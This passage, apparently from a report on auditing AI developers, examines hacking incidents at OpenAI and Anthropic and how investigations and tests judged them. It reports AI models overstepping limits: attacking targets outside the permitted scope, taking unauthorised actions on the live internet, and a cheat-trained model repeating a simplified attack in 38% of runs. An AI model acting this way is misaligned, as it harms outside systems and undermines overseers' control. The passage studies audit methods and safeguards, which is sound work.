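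The rates are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off and customers rarely give a model a hacking task with an incentive to leave the permitted targets. Good behavior in a simulation also doesn't rule out a real attack. When Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

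Testing also created the risk in both companies' hacking incidents, because the models were running hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which AISI reported on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

An audit scheme that calls for more tests of this kind can therefore increase the risk it is meant to measure. Before such a test, the auditor should try to escape the test environment herself, agree in writing which systems are in scope, and have someone watching who can stop the run. She should take the same precautions with her own equipment, since Anthropic's open connection was in an outside partner's environment.

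### Who chose the evidence

Most of the early warnings at OpenAI are known only from its own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises that report as describing a failure to notice or act on them. The outside investigators spent six days on the company's premises. Their remit did not cover the May incidents, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace misconduct to particular training runs and examine whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

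Disclosure has varied widely among reviews published since October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject, and its investigators had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Deeper access may have made METR's conclusions sounder, but outsiders are less able to check them.

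The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents is separate. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published the results yet.

The table covers four failures at two developers. It leaves out cases at Meta and Google that involved an outside testing partner, and the access to a Medicare portal that was reported late. Four failures are too few to estimate how often any check works, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts that didn't lead to an incident. Without knowing how many, an auditor can't calculate how much weight the June alert deserved.

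The way incidents come to light also makes records look more useful than model tests. Investigators reconstructed the hacking incidents from transcripts and logs, so the list could not include a failure that left no trace. But when a model test exposes a dangerous tendency and the developer fixes it before release, there is no incident to count. Nobody keeps a public record of failures that audits prevented, so the incidents can show what a check missed but not how often it succeeded.
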